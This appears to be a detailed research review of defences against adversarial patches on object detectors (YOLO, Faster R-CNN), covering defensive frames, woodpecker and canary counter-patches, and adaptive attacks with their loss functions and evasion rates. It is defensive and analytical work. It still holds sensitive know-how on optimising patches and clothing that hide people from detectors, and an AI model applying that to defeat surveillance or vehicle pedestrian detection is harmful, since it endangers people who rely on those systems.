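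The gradient is easy to compute, which makes the designers' test more credible in one way. Most of the defences that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner broke had looked strong because they obscured the gradient. A constant border doesn't do that, so an obscured gradient is unlikely to explain the AP that remained under the adaptive attack, although a short search could still explain it.

### The retest on YOLOv8

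Feng and colleagues needed an existing defence to compare with their own counter-patches, and they chose the frame because it was fast and had done well in their static tests. They trained a frame for YOLOv8 by following the original paper, then optimised patches to minimise

L = α·L_nps + β·L_tv + L_cls(x ⊕ p ⊕ s)

Here p is the adversarial patch and s is the finished frame. The first two terms are the printability and smoothness terms of Thys and colleagues. L_cls is the highest score for the attacked class, which YOLOv8 uses in place of objectness. The attack also used expectation over transformation, including random shifts in the patch's position that the original attack lacked. To get past the frame, the attacker only had to run the standard method on framed images.

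The attack evaded the frame on 357 of 488 images, or 73.2%. The rate varied across the four sources of images:

| Source of images | Evaded | Share |
|---|---|---|
| VOC07 (general photographs) | 90 of 105 | 86% |
| COCO (general photographs) | 87 of 128 | 68% |
| INRIA (pedestrians) | 87 of 135 | 64% |
| Their own real-world photographs | 93 of 120 | 78% |

Finding the patches took 104.65 hours in total on what was then a high-end consumer graphics card, or about 13 minutes per image.

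Poor training of the frame is unlikely to explain a result like this, given another of Feng and colleagues' experiments. They also made 100 static patches for YOLOv8, each for a single image, using the same basic attack and the same four sources. The frame's F1 score on these was 0.975, which is possible only if it caught at least 95% of them. So the frame worked very well against patches made for individual images until the attacker included it in the optimisation. The comparison isn't perfect, because the two experiments used different numbers of images and the adaptive attack had extra transformations, but it is still the clearest evidence in either paper of how much a static test can overstate how well this defence works.

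Feng and colleagues suggest that the frame failed because it never changes, which lets an attacker optimise an attack against it. Their own counter-patches fit this explanation, since in the same experiment they also failed often when fixed but never when randomised.

### Can both results be right?

The defence looks more effective at an AP of 44.49 under adaptive attack than at an evasion rate of 73%, partly because the two metrics measure different things. AP can't exceed the share of people the detector finds at the lowest threshold included in the calculation, so an AP of 44.49 means that YOLOv2 found at least 44% of the people and may have missed up to 56%. On INRIA, the dataset the two studies share, the attack by Feng and colleagues evaded the frame on 64% of the images. The two results are therefore closer than they first appear, although they aren't directly comparable because one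 is a share of people and the other is a share of images.

The attacks may also have used different kinds of patch. Feng and colleagues optimised a separate patch for every image, which lets the attacker exploit the exact pose, background and lighting. A person walking past a camera can't do this, because one printed patch has to work in every frame of the video. Yu and colleagues don't make clear whether they did the same. They write of generating "an adversarial patch" for all the framed test images, but their notation indexes the patch by image. If they used one patch for the whole set, their attacker had a harder task, so one would expect a higher AP under attack.

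The detectors also differ. YOLOv8 is several generations newer than YOLOv2, and neither group ran an adaptive attack on the frame with the other group's detector. The lower threshold in the later study would make evasion harder, since a person is hidden from YOLOv8 only when the score is below 0.25, compared with 0.5 in the earlier tests. Feng and colleagues don't give the width of their frame or explain how they adapted its training to a detector without objectness scores.

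The effect of attack effort can't be worked out from the papers. One paper reports hours but not steps, and the other reports neither. There is also no undefended baseline for the 488 images. If the same attack would have hidden nearly everyone from an unframed YOLOv8 in the same 13 minutes, then the frame stopped roughly a quarter of the attacks. If it would have succeeded on only 80% of the images, the frame did almost nothing. Settling this would require running the same attack on both detectors, with and without the frame, and reporting AP and evasion at several levels of effort.

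Feng and colleagues were promoting a rival defence, so they had a reason to want the frame to do badly. But a patch that evades the frame shows that the frame can be evaded, whatever their motives. A surviving AP of 44.49 shows only that one search, of unknown length, found no stronger patch. The retest should therefore count for more in judging whether an attacker with full knowledge can usually beat a fixed frame on a given picture, at least for YOLOv8. It is much weaker evidence about a patch that someone could print and wear.

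### Later tests by outsiders

Other tests of the frame are scarce, and the benchmark by Zheng and colleagues leaves it out. *A Real-Time Defense Against Object Vanishing Adversarial Patch Attacks for Object Detection* (Mu, 2024) used the frame as a baseline for a new defence for self-driving cars. The detector was YOLOv5s, and a static patch moved across dashcam footage, hiding many kinds of object at once. Under attack, AP averaged over the object classes was 20 with the frame and 22 without it, on a scale of 0 to 100. On clean footage, it was 43 with the frame and 46 without. This is weak evidence against the frame, because Mu gives no details of how it was trained for this detector, and the original design protects only people.

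Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran a more informative test in *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*. They weren't proposing a new defence, although two of them had worked on one of the nine they tested. They suspected that patch defences look good partly because the patches in the tests are small. Yu and colleagues had enlarged their patches by a factor of 1.5, which left AP at 44.72 with the frame and 10.82 without it. They saw no need to go further, because a bigger patch would extend beyond the person. Clothing avoids this limit because a shirt and trousers can cover most of the body without looking out of place.

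Zhang and colleagues optimised patterns for whole outfits on a three-dimensional model of a person. They did not optimise any of the patterns against the frame, so these are static attacks with respect to it. In digital tests on Faster R-CNN, the frame raised AP from 0.03 to only 1.51. On FCOS, another detector, it raised AP from 0.05 to 6.74, the best result of the nine defences they tried on that detector. On harmless clothes with a random pattern, the frame lowered AP from 88.52 to 73.25 on Faster R-CNN but raised it from 63.67 to 76.15 on FCOS. The drop on Faster R-CNN is a far larger side effect than the frame's designers found on clean photographs.

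They then had the clothes made and filmed two people turning around in them. An outfit optimised against the undefended Faster R-CNN hid its wearer in 96.09% of the video frames without the border and 72.66% with it. Another outfit, optimised jointly against the undefended detector and versions with two other defences, hid its wearer in 81.25% of the video frames with the border. The border did much better against an outfit optimised only against feature norm clipping, cutting its success from 78.12% to 33.59%. It also helped more when the wearer was over six metres from the camera.

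These clothes address part of the objection to the retest on YOLOv8, because one printed pattern had to work from every angle and the attacker couldn't tailor it to a single picture. They also defeated the border most of the time. Zhang and colleagues didn't optimise any outfit with the border in place, so a determined attacker may well be able to exceed 81.25%.

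## Patches inserted beside a suspected object: woodpecker and canary

A defensive frame is the same around every picture and may be far from the person it is meant to help. The method of Feng and colleagues (preprint 2023; IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy 2025) first looks for places where an attack may be hiding someone. It inserts a small trained patch at each one, runs the detector again, compares the results, and labels the picture as attacked or clean. This is an easier task than the frame's, because the method can correctly flag an attack without finding everyone in the picture.

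### Finding the candidate boxes

The detector first runs as usual, but the software also checks the boxes it would normally discard. A box that may contain a person becomes a candidate if its score is below the reporting threshold but above a lower limit, which is 0.05 for YOLO detectors and 0.075 for Faster R-CNN. The software merges overlapping candidates if the merged box still scores above the limit. If it finds no candidates, it treats the picture as clean and stops.

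Feng and colleagues chose these limits with a points system. For each detector, they took 50 or 100 attacked pictures and the clean originals. They gave one point for a candidate box around an attacked person, another if that box closely matched the person's true position, and a third if there was no candidate box around an unattacked person. If each pair of pictures could earn three points, the maximum was 300 for YOLOv2 and 150 for Faster R-CNN. YOLOv2 earned 285 with a limit of 0.05 and between 271 and 280 with limits of 0.025, 0.075 and 0.1, so the exact limit matters little. Faster R-CNN earned at most 114, so its candidate boxes are less useful to the method.

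In the earlier toy example, the adversarial patch lowered a person's logit from 2 to −2, a score of 0.12, which is still high enough to leave a candidate box. To remove that box too, the attacker would have to push the logit below −2.94, a reduction of almost 5 instead of just over 2. The table below adds a woodpecker that raises the logit by 3, a zebra picture used as a canary, with a logit of 1.5, and a blurred figure in a clean picture. These numbers are also invented.

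| Picture | Candidate box | Patch inserted | Score in the second run | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person hidden by an adversarial patch | 0.12 | woodpecker | person 0.73 | alarm |
| Person hidden by an adversarial patch | 0.12 | canary | zebra 0.18 | alarm |
| Blurred figure, no attack | 0.10 | canary | zebra 0.82 | no alarm |
| Blurred figure, no attack | 0.10 | woodpecker | person 0.69 | false alarm |

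A woodpecker that raised the score of every weak box by 3 would cause false alarms for many half-visible people. To be useful, it has to raise the score of a person under attack more than the score of someone who is merely hard to see.

### Training the woodpecker

Each training pair consists of a clean picture x and the same picture with an adversarial patch p. Feng and colleagues used only 120 attacked pictures each for YOLOv2, YOLOR and YOLOv8, 60 for YOLOv4, and 16 for Faster R-CNN, with the same number of clean ones. They trained separate patches for each detector.

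The woodpecker w starts as random noise. They adjust its pixels to minimise

L_woodpecker = λ_w · L(objects in x + w) + L(objects in x + p + w)

Here L is a detection loss, the sum of the errors in objectness, class and box position, except that for YOLOv8 it omits objectness. The objects are those the detector found in the clean picture. The first term keeps the woodpecker from disrupting the detection of people who were already visible. The second term falls when people hidden by the adversarial patch reappear in the right place with the right label. The weight λ_w is 1, so both terms count equally.

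The woodpecker therefore has nearly the same purpose as the defensive frame, which is to reproduce the detector's output on the clean picture. The printed formula has no separate term for false alarms like the one in the toy example, where the detector reports a person where the clean picture had none. The objectness loss may cover these if it also includes the empty parts of the picture, as it usually does in detector training.

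### Training the canary

The canary c starts as a picture of something a surveillance camera rarely sees, such as a zebra, an elephant or a giraffe. The loss is

L_canary = λ_c · L(c in x) − L(c in x + p)

L is again the detection loss, now computed for the canary. Because of the minus sign, the total falls when the detector finds the canary in the clean picture and when it misses the canary in the attacked one. Training takes at most 50 passes through the data, and the trained canary still looks like a zebra.

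Feng and colleagues set λ_c, the weight on the canary's loss in clean pictures, to 2 so that the canary doesn't become too fragile. Suppose that the loss for each picture is −log P, where P is the probability that the detector finds the canary, and that training minimizes the weighted clean loss minus the attacked loss. A sturdy canary has P = 0.9 in clean pictures and 0.2 in attacked ones, and a fragile canary has 0.6 and 0.1. With a weight of 1, the fragile canary has the lower total, −1.79 against −1.50, but a weight of 2 gives the sturdy canary the lower total, −1.40 against −1.28. The heavier weight makes sense because a canary that the detector misses in 40% of clean pictures would be useless as an alarm.

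A stronger adversarial patch is harder for a woodpecker to overcome, but it may make a canary's task easier, because a canary only has to be disturbed by the patch. The canary resembles a honeypot, a deliberate weakness that a defender plants to notice attacks.

### From the second run to an alarm

The software can insert each patch at the centre of the candidate box or 30 pixels above, below, left or right of the centre. Each position has its own trained patch. If a patch would fall partly outside the picture, the software shifts the whole patch back inside. A picture with several candidate boxes gets several patches.

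With canaries alone, the software raises an alarm if the detector misses any of them. With woodpeckers alone, it raises an alarm if the second run reports a person that the first run did not. The combined mode starts with the canary and stops with an alarm if the detector misses it. Otherwise, the software replaces the canary with a woodpecker and runs the detector a third time. Either patch can trigger the alarm, so the combined mode catches everything that either would catch alone, but it also raises the false alarms of both.

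If there is no alarm, the software returns the output of the first run. The inserted patches can therefore worsen the detection of people in a clean picture only if they cause a false alarm. This is an advantage over the frame, which is in every picture given to the detector.

The software can also choose the position and the canary at random for each picture, to guard against attackers who know the defence. In the main tests, however, Feng and colleagues always used a zebra as the canary and placed the patch at the centre of the candidate box.

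### Results against static attacks

The test set contains 6,800 digital pictures and 1,960 photographs with adversarial patches, along with 6,071 different clean originals. The attacks, all static, are Adv-Patch, TC-EGA (adversarial textures), Naturalistic (patches that resemble ordinary pictures), and UPC (camouflage that makes the detector mislabel a person, for instance as a dog). The woodpeckers and canaries for YOLO were trained only on Adv-Patch, and those for Faster R-CNN only on TC-EGA.

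The comparison includes the defensive frame, local gradient smoothing and three other defences. DetectorGuard checks the detector's output against a second network's map of likely objects. ObjectSeeker runs the detector on many parts of the picture separately. SAC trains a network to find adversarial patches and masks them.

| Defence | F1, known attacks | F1, unseen attacks | F1, all | False positives |
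|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient smoothing | 0.610 | 0.617 | 0.622 | 5.8% |
| Defensive frame | 0.689 | 0.769 | 0.749 | 5.3% |
| DetectorGuard | 0.278 | 0.527 | 0.458 | 15.5% |
| ObjectSeeker | 0.814 | 0.716 | 0.807 | 28.2% |
| SAC | 0.828 | 0.037 | 0.445 | 0.4% |
| Woodpecker | 0.895 | 0.873 | 0.885 | 1.4% |
| Canary | 0.953 | 0.926 | 0.948 | 4.9% |
| Combined | 0.961 | 0.947 | 0.964 | 5.5% |

The F1 scores and false positive rates imply that the woodpecker caught about 80% of the attacked pictures, the canary about 93%, and the combined mode about 97%. The combined mode's overall F1 score is higher than its score on either known or unseen attacks alone. The paper doesn't explain this, but it may be because the two groups share clean pictures, which the overall score counts only once.

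SAC shows why the scores on unseen attacks matter more. It scored 0.996 on Adv-Patch pictures for YOLOv8, better than the combined mode's 0.971, but only 0.037 on attacks it hadn't been trained on. Feng and colleagues think it recognised adversarial patches it had already seen. If so, the known-attack tests may contain some of the same patterns as the training data, which could inflate their own method's scores too. But the combined mode lost only 0.014 on unseen attacks, so it can't depend much on memorised patterns. Feng and colleagues suggest that different attacks disturb the detector in similar ways, which is plausible, but they didn't test it.

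The claim that these attacks were unseen is also better supported in the published paper than in the preprint. In the 2023 preprint, Feng and colleagues chose the limit for candidate boxes and the patch size using pictures from all four attacks. For the published version, they used Adv-Patch or TC-EGA alone, then checked that a limit of 0.05 also suited the other three attacks on YOLOv2.

The 8,760 attacked pictures may contain only 19 adversarial patterns. Feng and colleagues generated patches for 19 combinations of attack and detector, then pasted them into pictures or printed them, and they may have made only one patch for each combination. If so, a high score shows that the defence works on many backgrounds, but is weaker evidence of how it would do against a new patch.

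Their 100 single-picture patches for YOLOv8 partly address this. The canary and the combined mode had perfect F1 scores on these, and the woodpecker scored 0.995. The researchers were surprised that these attacks were easier to catch. A likely reason is that a patch tuned to one exact picture stops working after almost any change to it. Even gradient smoothing scored 0.923 on these pictures, compared with 0.493 on the main Adv-Patch pictures for the same detector. This test therefore provides little evidence about robustness to patches that have to work in many pictures.

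### Differences between detectors

The woodpecker did worst on digital pictures for Faster R-CNN. Its F1 score against TC-EGA was 0.609, even though it was trained on that attack. Since it had so few false positives, that score means it caught only about 44% of the attacked pictures. The 16 attacked training pictures may have been too few, and candidate boxes are harder to place on this detector. The canary did better, and the combined mode reached 0.828.

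The published paper gives only F1 scores for these tests, but the preprint gives precision and recall separately, which shows how the two patches complement each other. For UPC attacks on Faster R-CNN in VOC07 images, Feng and colleagues reported a recall of 0.485 for the canary, 0.714 for the woodpecker and 0.857 for the two combined. Precision fell from 1.000 for the woodpecker alone to 0.849 for the combination, so the gain in recall came with more false alarms.

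The method did better on photographs of printed patches than on digital pictures. The combined mode scored at least 0.995 in every test with photographs. This is encouraging because Feng and colleagues describe training the published patches only on digital attacks, whereas the preprint used a separate set for photographs. But the photographs may have been easy, since none of the methods tested on them in the preprint, including gradient smoothing and the frame, raised a false alarm on a clean photograph.

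### How much do the inserted patches add?

Every alarm depends on a candidate box from the first run, so the candidate boxes could serve as an alarm on their own. Of the 6,071 clean pictures, 15.5% had candidate boxes around objects that nobody had attacked. If those are all the clean pictures with a candidate box, an alarm triggered by any candidate box would have a false positive rate of 15.5%. It would catch at least as many attacks as the combined mode, which never flags a picture without a candidate box. Its F1 score would be about 0.92 or higher, better than the woodpecker's and not far below the canary's, and it would need no trained patch or second run.

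Feng and colleagues don't report this baseline, and it changes what their results mean. Most of the high F1 score comes from checking for the candidate boxes that hiding attacks leave behind. The inserted patches add a way to clear pictures that weren't attacked. Of the clean pictures with a candidate box, the woodpecker cleared about 91% and the canary about 68%. The detector missed the canary in roughly a third of these pictures.

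The false positive rate would depend heavily on the scene. An empty corridor produces few candidate boxes, so the software would rarely insert anything. A crowded station has many half-visible people, and a single missing canary sets off the alarm, so the rate there may be far higher than the 5.5% measured on this test set.

False positives also matter more when attacks are rare. If 100 out of 100,000 pictures were attacked, the combined mode would flag about 97 of them and about 5,500 clean pictures, so only one alarm in 58 would be real. The woodpecker alone would flag about 80 attacked pictures and 1,400 clean ones, so one alarm in 18 or 19 would be real. The combined mode has the higher F1 score because attacked pictures make up more than half of the test set. A security team with limited time to check alarms might still prefer the woodpecker.

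### An alarm is not a restored detection

The F1 scores measure only whether the defense raises an alarm correctly. If an attack hides three people and the woodpecker restores detection of one, the picture counts as a success. The canary isn't designed to restore any detections. Feng and colleagues don't report how much AP the woodpecker restores, so it can't be compared with the frame on that measure.

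How much this matters depends on the use. At a security entrance, a guard can respond to an alarm by going to look. A self-driving car has to locate the pedestrian, so a warning that somebody may be hidden is much less useful. The woodpecker's second run provides a box for each person it recovers, but nobody can rely on those boxes without knowing how many people are still missed and how many of the new boxes are wrong.

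In their benchmark, Zheng and colleagues found that AP for the attacked object is a better measure of a defence's performance than the commonly used patch-detection accuracy. They compared other defences, but their finding is a good reason to measure AP for the woodpecker too.

### Does the woodpecker need its pattern?

Feng and colleagues tested whether the woodpecker reveals a hidden person simply by covering part of the adversarial patch. They replaced the woodpecker with blank, black, grey and noise-filled blocks. The person stayed hidden with each of these but reappeared with the woodpecker. The person also reappeared in one example where the woodpecker barely touches the adversarial patch and in another where the two don't touch at all.

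These examples show that a second patch can restore detection without covering the adversarial patch, and that the woodpecker's pattern can do so where a plain grey block can't. They don't show how often, because they are only a few pictures without counts. An F1 score for grey blocks over the whole test set would have settled this, and the same code could have produced it.

The examples also don't show whether the pattern counteracts the adversarial patch or simply looks enough like a person to lift any nearby box over the threshold. The woodpecker produced a new person detection in only about 9% of the clean pictures that had a candidate box, which is evidence against the second explanation. But some of those boxes may have scored much lower than the boxes of attacked people, in which case a general boost would also have left them below the threshold. A fair test would compare attacked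 and clean boxes that start with the same score.

### Size and position

Feng and colleagues tried square patches from 20 to 200 pixels wide, in steps of 20. Canaries worked best at 60 pixels for YOLOv2 and YOLOv4, 80 for YOLOv8, and 120 for YOLOR and Faster R-CNN. Woodpeckers worked best at about the same widths, except for YOLOR, where the best width was 140 pixels.

A very small woodpecker performs poorly, presumably because it has too few pixels to affect the detector's output. On YOLOv2, its F1 score was 0.485 at 20 pixels and 0.906 at 60. Enlarging the woodpecker can also lower the score, which on YOLOv4 fell from 0.841 at 60 pixels to 0.438 at 200.

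Enlarging a canary can make it fail abruptly. The YOLOv4 canary scored 0.805 at 100 pixels and 0.039 at 120. A canary that the detector never found would have flagged every picture and scored about 0.67, so a score near zero means that the detector kept finding the canary even in attacked pictures, apparently because it was no longer fragile at that size. The scores at larger sizes rise and fall without a clear pattern, which suggests that the training may be unstable. Anyone who uses the method on a new detector has to repeat the search for a working size.

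Position matters much less. On YOLOv8, zebra, elephant and giraffe canaries scored between 0.935 and 0.992 in all five positions, across three datasets. Woodpecker scores varied more, from 0.850 to 0.971. In a preliminary experiment, Feng and colleagues made the woodpecker larger for larger candidate boxes, and the F1 score rose by about 2%.

### Time per picture

On YOLOv2, with a high-end consumer graphics card, the combined mode took 94 to 136 milliseconds for an attacked picture and 82 to 92 for a clean one. On the same detector, the frame took 40 to 48 milliseconds for an attacked picture, and ObjectSeeker took about four seconds. Feng and colleagues report a speed of about ten frames per second for their method. The combined mode was slower on YOLOv4, taking up to 143 milliseconds for an attacked picture, or seven frames per second.

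The combined mode can run the detector three times but seldom needs to. Most clean pictures have no candidate boxes and need only the first run. In most attacked pictures, the canary reveals the attack, so the software skips the woodpecker. Feng and colleagues also suggest checking a random selection of frames, which would suit a surveillance camera because a person usually stays in view for many frames.

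### When the patches fail

The canary produces false alarms mainly against complicated backgrounds, where the detector can miss it without any attack. It can also miss an attack if the adversarial patch is strong enough to hide the person but too weak to disrupt detection of the canary. The woodpecker tends to fail when the person would be hard to recognise anyway. Its false alarms sometimes occur near the edge of the picture, where it can make the detector mistake a fragment of the scene for a person.

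The two patches often fail on different pictures, so using both catches more attacks. The canary's false alarm rate is 4.9% and the woodpecker's is 1.4%, which add up to 6.3%. The combined rate is only 5.5%, so more than half of the woodpecker's false alarms were on pictures that the canary also flagged.

The method still seems to work when a picture contains several adversarial patches. Feng and colleagues tested it on 150 pictures with three to eight patches each, and it flagged 149. Training the defensive patches for a particular place may also help. The researchers took 20 pictures from each of their indoor and outdoor settings, attacked YOLOv2 with all four attacks, and trained new defensive patches on the results. The combined mode then had a perfect F1 score on their photographs. But the training included every attack used in the test, so the result doesn't show how well these patches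 would work against a new one.

### Protecting other objects

Everything so far concerns people, but the same procedure can train patches for other objects. On YOLOv8, the combined mode scored 0.965 for cars, 0.920 for bicycles, 0.870 for trains and 0.830 for dogs. The woodpecker alone scored much lower on trains (0.683) and dogs (0.606). These tests used 338 attacked pictures in total, all made with Adv-Patch.

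Patches trained for one kind of object sometimes protect another. Patches trained for cars did almost as well on hidden people as those trained for people. But when a canary trained for people was used to protect bicycles, the F1 score fell from 0.920 to 0.786. Feng and colleagues also trained one set on people, cars and bicycles together. It scored lower than the specialised patches by 0.029 for the canary, 0.006 for the woodpecker and 0.043 for the combination. They recommend specialised patches when the defender knows what needs protecting.

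That advice suits a camera that watches for people. A self-driving car has to recognise many kinds of objects, so its software would have to either use a shared set of patches, with some loss of accuracy, or insert several specialised patches and perhaps run the detector more often.

The method can also flag attacks that change an object's label. Feng and colleagues made 147 driving sequences in which YOLOv3 mistook cars for pedestrians. The combined mode scored 0.834, compared with 0.781 for PercepGuard, a defence that checks whether an object's motion fits its label.

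### Related designs that change the whole picture

A "defense filter" from 2024, which Zhang and colleagues describe in their review of earlier work, is related to both the frame and the woodpecker. It is an image of noise that its designers optimised together with an attacking patch. Software blends the filter into the entire input, so it doesn't depend on candidate boxes, but blending also weakens whatever is already in the picture. If the filter made up a fifth of each pixel's value, for example, both the adversarial patch and the person would lose a fifth of their contrast.

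*DisPatch* (2025) uses a diffusion model, an image-generating network, to regenerate the entire picture. It then identifies the adversarial regions of the original and replaces only those with their regenerated versions. *DisPatch* contrasts this kind of defence, which cleans the picture so that detection can continue, with patches such as the canary and woodpecker, which probe for an attack.

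## Adaptive attacks on fixed and randomised counter-patches

The high F1 scores for the woodpecker and canary came from tests against attackers who ignored them. Feng and colleagues also tested the defence on 488 images with YOLOv8 against an attacker who knows about it. This attacker has the detector, the defence's code, and every canary and woodpecker the defender has prepared. If the software picks one at random for each image, the attacker knows everything except which one it picks.

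### The attacker's two losses

To beat a canary, an adversarial patch p has to hide the person in the first run and leave the canary recognisable in the second. Feng and colleagues minimise

L_ac = Σ [α·L_nps + β·L_tv + L_cls + L(c in x + p)], summed over every canary c in the defender's set

The first three terms, printability, smoothness and the highest score for a person, make up the ordinary hiding attack on YOLOv8. The last term is the detection loss for the canary in the attacked picture. The attacker trains the patch to lower this loss, which the defender trained the canary to raise.

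To beat a woodpecker, the patch has to keep the person hidden after the woodpecker arrives:

L_aw = Σ [α·L_nps + β·L_tv + L_cls(x + p + w)], summed over every woodpecker w in the defender's set

Each sum has one term if the defender always uses the same counter-patch, and covers every possible pick if the defender chooses at random. The random case amounts to expectation over transformation with the defence as one of the transformations. The attack also randomly varies the adversarial patch, as it did against the frame.

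The printed woodpecker loss has no term for the picture without a woodpecker, which seems to be an omission. When there is no alarm, the software returns the output of its first run, which uses that picture, so the patch has to hide the person there too. A woodpecker normally raises a person's score, so a patch that works with one will usually work without one. But a patch optimised only with woodpeckers in the picture could come to depend on them. Adding L_cls(x + p) to the loss would fix this with little extra computation.

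### Results for four deployments

Feng and colleagues tested each kind of counter-patch in a fixed and a random version. The fixed canary was a giraffe to the left of the candidate box. The random canary was a giraffe, elephant or zebra on the left or the right, for six possible patterns. The woodpecker was on the left in the fixed version and on the left or the right in the random one.

| Deployment | Patterns | Images evaded | Total hours | Minutes per image |
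|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed canary | 1 | 338 (69.3%) | 381 | 47 |
| Random canary | 6 | 0 | 906 | 111 |
| Fixed woodpecker | 1 | 228 (46.7%) | 333 | 41 |
| Random woodpecker | 2 | 0 | 434 | 53 |

The attack evaded the fixed canary at similar rates on all four sources of images, between 68% and 73%. Its success against the fixed woodpecker varied more, from 53% to 59% on images from public datasets to only 20% (24 of 120) on photographs the researchers took themselves. The attack evaded the defensive frame on 357 of the same 488 images (73%).

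They then spent about two weeks testing an adapted version of the Naturalistic attack, which they had not used to train the counter-patches, on 200 more images. It did not evade either random deployment on any image. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Naturalistic is limited to patches that a generative network can produce, which makes it harder to find one that works against several counter-patches at once. The paper also gives no results for this attack against the fixed canary or woodpecker, so there is no evidence that the adapted version can beat any counter-patch.

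The programme committee of the IEEE symposium credits the method of Feng and colleagues with competitive results even against adaptive attacks, in the review published with their paper.

### The zeros can't mean that every single frame is safe

An attacker could ignore the right-hand woodpecker and use the patches that beat the left-hand one, which work on 46.7% of the images. If the software picks a side at random, it picks the left half the time, so the attacker should evade the defence on about 23% of single frames (114 of the 488 images), even if none of the patches beats the right-hand woodpecker. The same reasoning for the canary gives 69.3% divided by six, or about 12% of single frames (56 images). Feng and colleagues don't make this calculation, but it follows from their counts if the fixed counter-patches are also in the random sets.

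An attacker who knows the defence can therefore get about 114 and 56 evasions without new optimisation, but the paper reports zero for both. Luck can't explain this, since the chance of 228 coin flips all landing the same way is effectively nil.

"Bypass" may have meant beating every pattern in the set. Feng and colleagues never define the word, but they write that a patch must work on all of the possible augmented pictures to "completely evade" the defence, and they claim in the introduction that attackers can't "completely bypass" it. On this reading, the zeros mean that the search found no patch that beat both woodpeckers or all six canaries. A patch that beat five of the six canaries would still count as a failure for the attacker, even though it would get past the software on five frames out of six.

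Alternatively, the researchers may have made one random pick per image and counted the evasions. In that case, the zeros would indicate a weak attack, because the patches optimised against both woodpeckers would have done worse than those already made for the left-hand one. A sensible attacker would have used the earlier patches instead.

I think the first reading is more likely, given the wording. Either way, the zeros don't support the claim that a random deployment stops an informed attacker on any given frame. The 23% is also a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve with a single frame, because on images where the left-hand woodpecker withstood the attack, the attacker could have tried to beat the right-hand one. The paper gives no counts for that.

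Reporting how many patterns each patch beat would settle most of this. Testing 228 existing patches against the right-hand woodpecker, with two detector runs per image, would take less than a minute at the speeds reported in the paper.

### Is the randomness doing the work?

Going from one woodpecker to two cut the number of evasions from 228 to 0, a surprisingly sharp drop. If the two positions were equally hard to beat, and success on one were independent of success on the other, an attacker would beat both on about 22% of the images. Beating both at once with the same patch is harder, so one would expect fewer evasions than that, but perhaps not zero.

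The right-hand woodpecker may simply be better than the left-hand one. In static tests of five positions on YOLOv8, it had the highest F1 score on all three public datasets, while the left-hand one had the lowest on two of them. The adaptive test therefore put its fixed woodpecker in one of the weakest positions, then added the strongest position for the random version. Feng and colleagues didn't test a fixed woodpecker on the right, but if no patch could beat it, then no patch could beat both woodpeckers, and the right-hand one alone would have had a perfect score without any randomness.

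This explanation fits the canaries less well, because their static scores hardly differ between positions. With canaries, the attacker has to keep six different objects recognisable, and it is more plausible that no small patch can do that.

If no patch beats every pattern, the defender could try them all instead of picking one at random. The software could insert the left-hand woodpecker, run the detector, then do the same with the right-hand one, and raise an alarm if either reveals a person. On the first reading of the zeros, this would have caught all 488 attacks with one more detector run per image. With six canaries, it would take up to five more runs. It would also produce every pattern's false alarms. Picking at random saves that time but misses the attack whenever the patch can beat the chosen pattern.

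Feng and colleagues compare their randomisation with two techniques from software security. A stack cookie is a secret value that a program keeps in memory and checks for signs of tampering. Address space layout randomisation moves parts of a program to unpredictable places in memory. The comparison makes the counter-patches seem harder to predict than they are, because a random 32-bit value has about four billion possibilities, whereas the random canary has six and the random woodpecker two.

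They also argue that the number of combinations of objects and positions is infinite in theory. But a patch that beats one canary will probably also beat the same canary moved by one pixel. The attacker's success depends on the share of patterns that a single patch can beat. If that share is half, the attacker evades the defence on half of the frames, whether the defender has two patterns or two thousand. Adding patterns helps only to the extent that they fail against different patches.

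### Repeated picks over a video

Randomness is more useful when the attacker has to get past it many times. If a patch beats a fraction q of the patterns, and the software picks a new pattern independently for each frame, the chance of getting through k frames without an alarm is q^k.

| Patterns the patch beats | 1 frame | 5 frames | 10 frames | 30 frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 6 | 17% | 0.01% | below 0.01% | below 0.01% |
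| 1 of 2 | 50% | 3% | 0.1% | below 0.01% |
| 5 of 6 | 83% | 40% | 16% | 0.4% |

Feng and colleagues report ten frames per second, so ten frames last one second. An attacker who can beat only one woodpecker is therefore very unlikely to cross a camera's view unnoticed. Combining the table with the evasion rates lowers the attacker's odds further. A patch for the left-hand woodpecker has about a 23% chance of getting through one frame, 1.5% for five frames and 0.05% for ten, even if a patch that works in one frame keeps working in the rest.

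This only helps if the software picks a side independently for each frame. If it chose a side when it started up and kept it all day, the attacker would still get through half the time, however long the video. Picking again for each frame takes no extra work, but it is easy to overlook because a single-image test wouldn't reveal the mistake.

The table assumes that one alarm is enough to catch the attacker, but the canary raised a false alarm on 4.9% of clean images. If these errors were independent, 30 clean frames would produce at least one false alarm 78% of the time, and a guard would soon stop responding to single alarms.

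A more practical rule is to count alarms. Over 30 frames, a clean scene would produce one or two on average, a patch that beats half of the patterns about 15, and a patch that beats five out of six about five. The defender could easily tell the first patch from a clean scene, but would need a longer video to be confident about the second. False alarms from a fixed camera are unlikely to be independent, because the same cluttered background stays in view. Some cameras might raise them almost constantly and others never, so each would need its own baseline.

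Counting over time is no help when the attacker needs only one frame, for example at a gate that takes a single photograph.

As in the test of the frame, the attacker optimised a new patch for each image. The evasion rates for the fixed versions, and the odds calculated from them, are therefore probably too pessimistic for printed patches.

### How hard did the search try?

Even if "bypass" meant beating every pattern, the zeros could come from a strong defence or a weak search. A weak search is a serious possibility, because Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, and later Tramèr and colleagues, often did better than the designers' own attacks.

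A few checks help to tell whether the defence is robust or the attack was too weak. Running the attack for more steps shows whether the number of evasions was still rising when the search stopped. Starting it from several different random patches shows whether it got stuck by chance. Plotting the loss at each step shows whether the search was making progress. Enlarging the patch is perhaps the most informative check, because an attacker who can cover the whole person and much of the scene should be able to evade detection. If evasions stay at zero at every size, something is wrong with the attack.

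| Check | Reported for the random deployments? |
|---|---|
| More steps | No, only total hours |
| Several starting patches | No |
| Loss curves | No |
| Larger patches | No |
| The same attack on an easier target | Yes, the fixed deployments |
| A second kind of attack | Yes, Naturalistic on 200 images |

The fifth row counts in favour of Feng and colleagues because their attack beat the fixed canary on 338 images. This shows that the code works, the gradients are usable, and the inserted patches don't block the optimisation. Many designers' tests don't show even this much. Feng and colleagues also attacked DetectorGuard, the defence that relies on a second network, and say that fooling both networks together wasn't difficult, though they give no numbers.

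The paper presents the computing time of the attacks, more than 37 days for the canary and 18 for the woodpecker, as evidence that the random versions are hard to beat. These times are less impressive given that they cover 488 images. Each image in the random woodpecker test received 53 minutes, and an attacker who needs only one patch could spend much longer on it.
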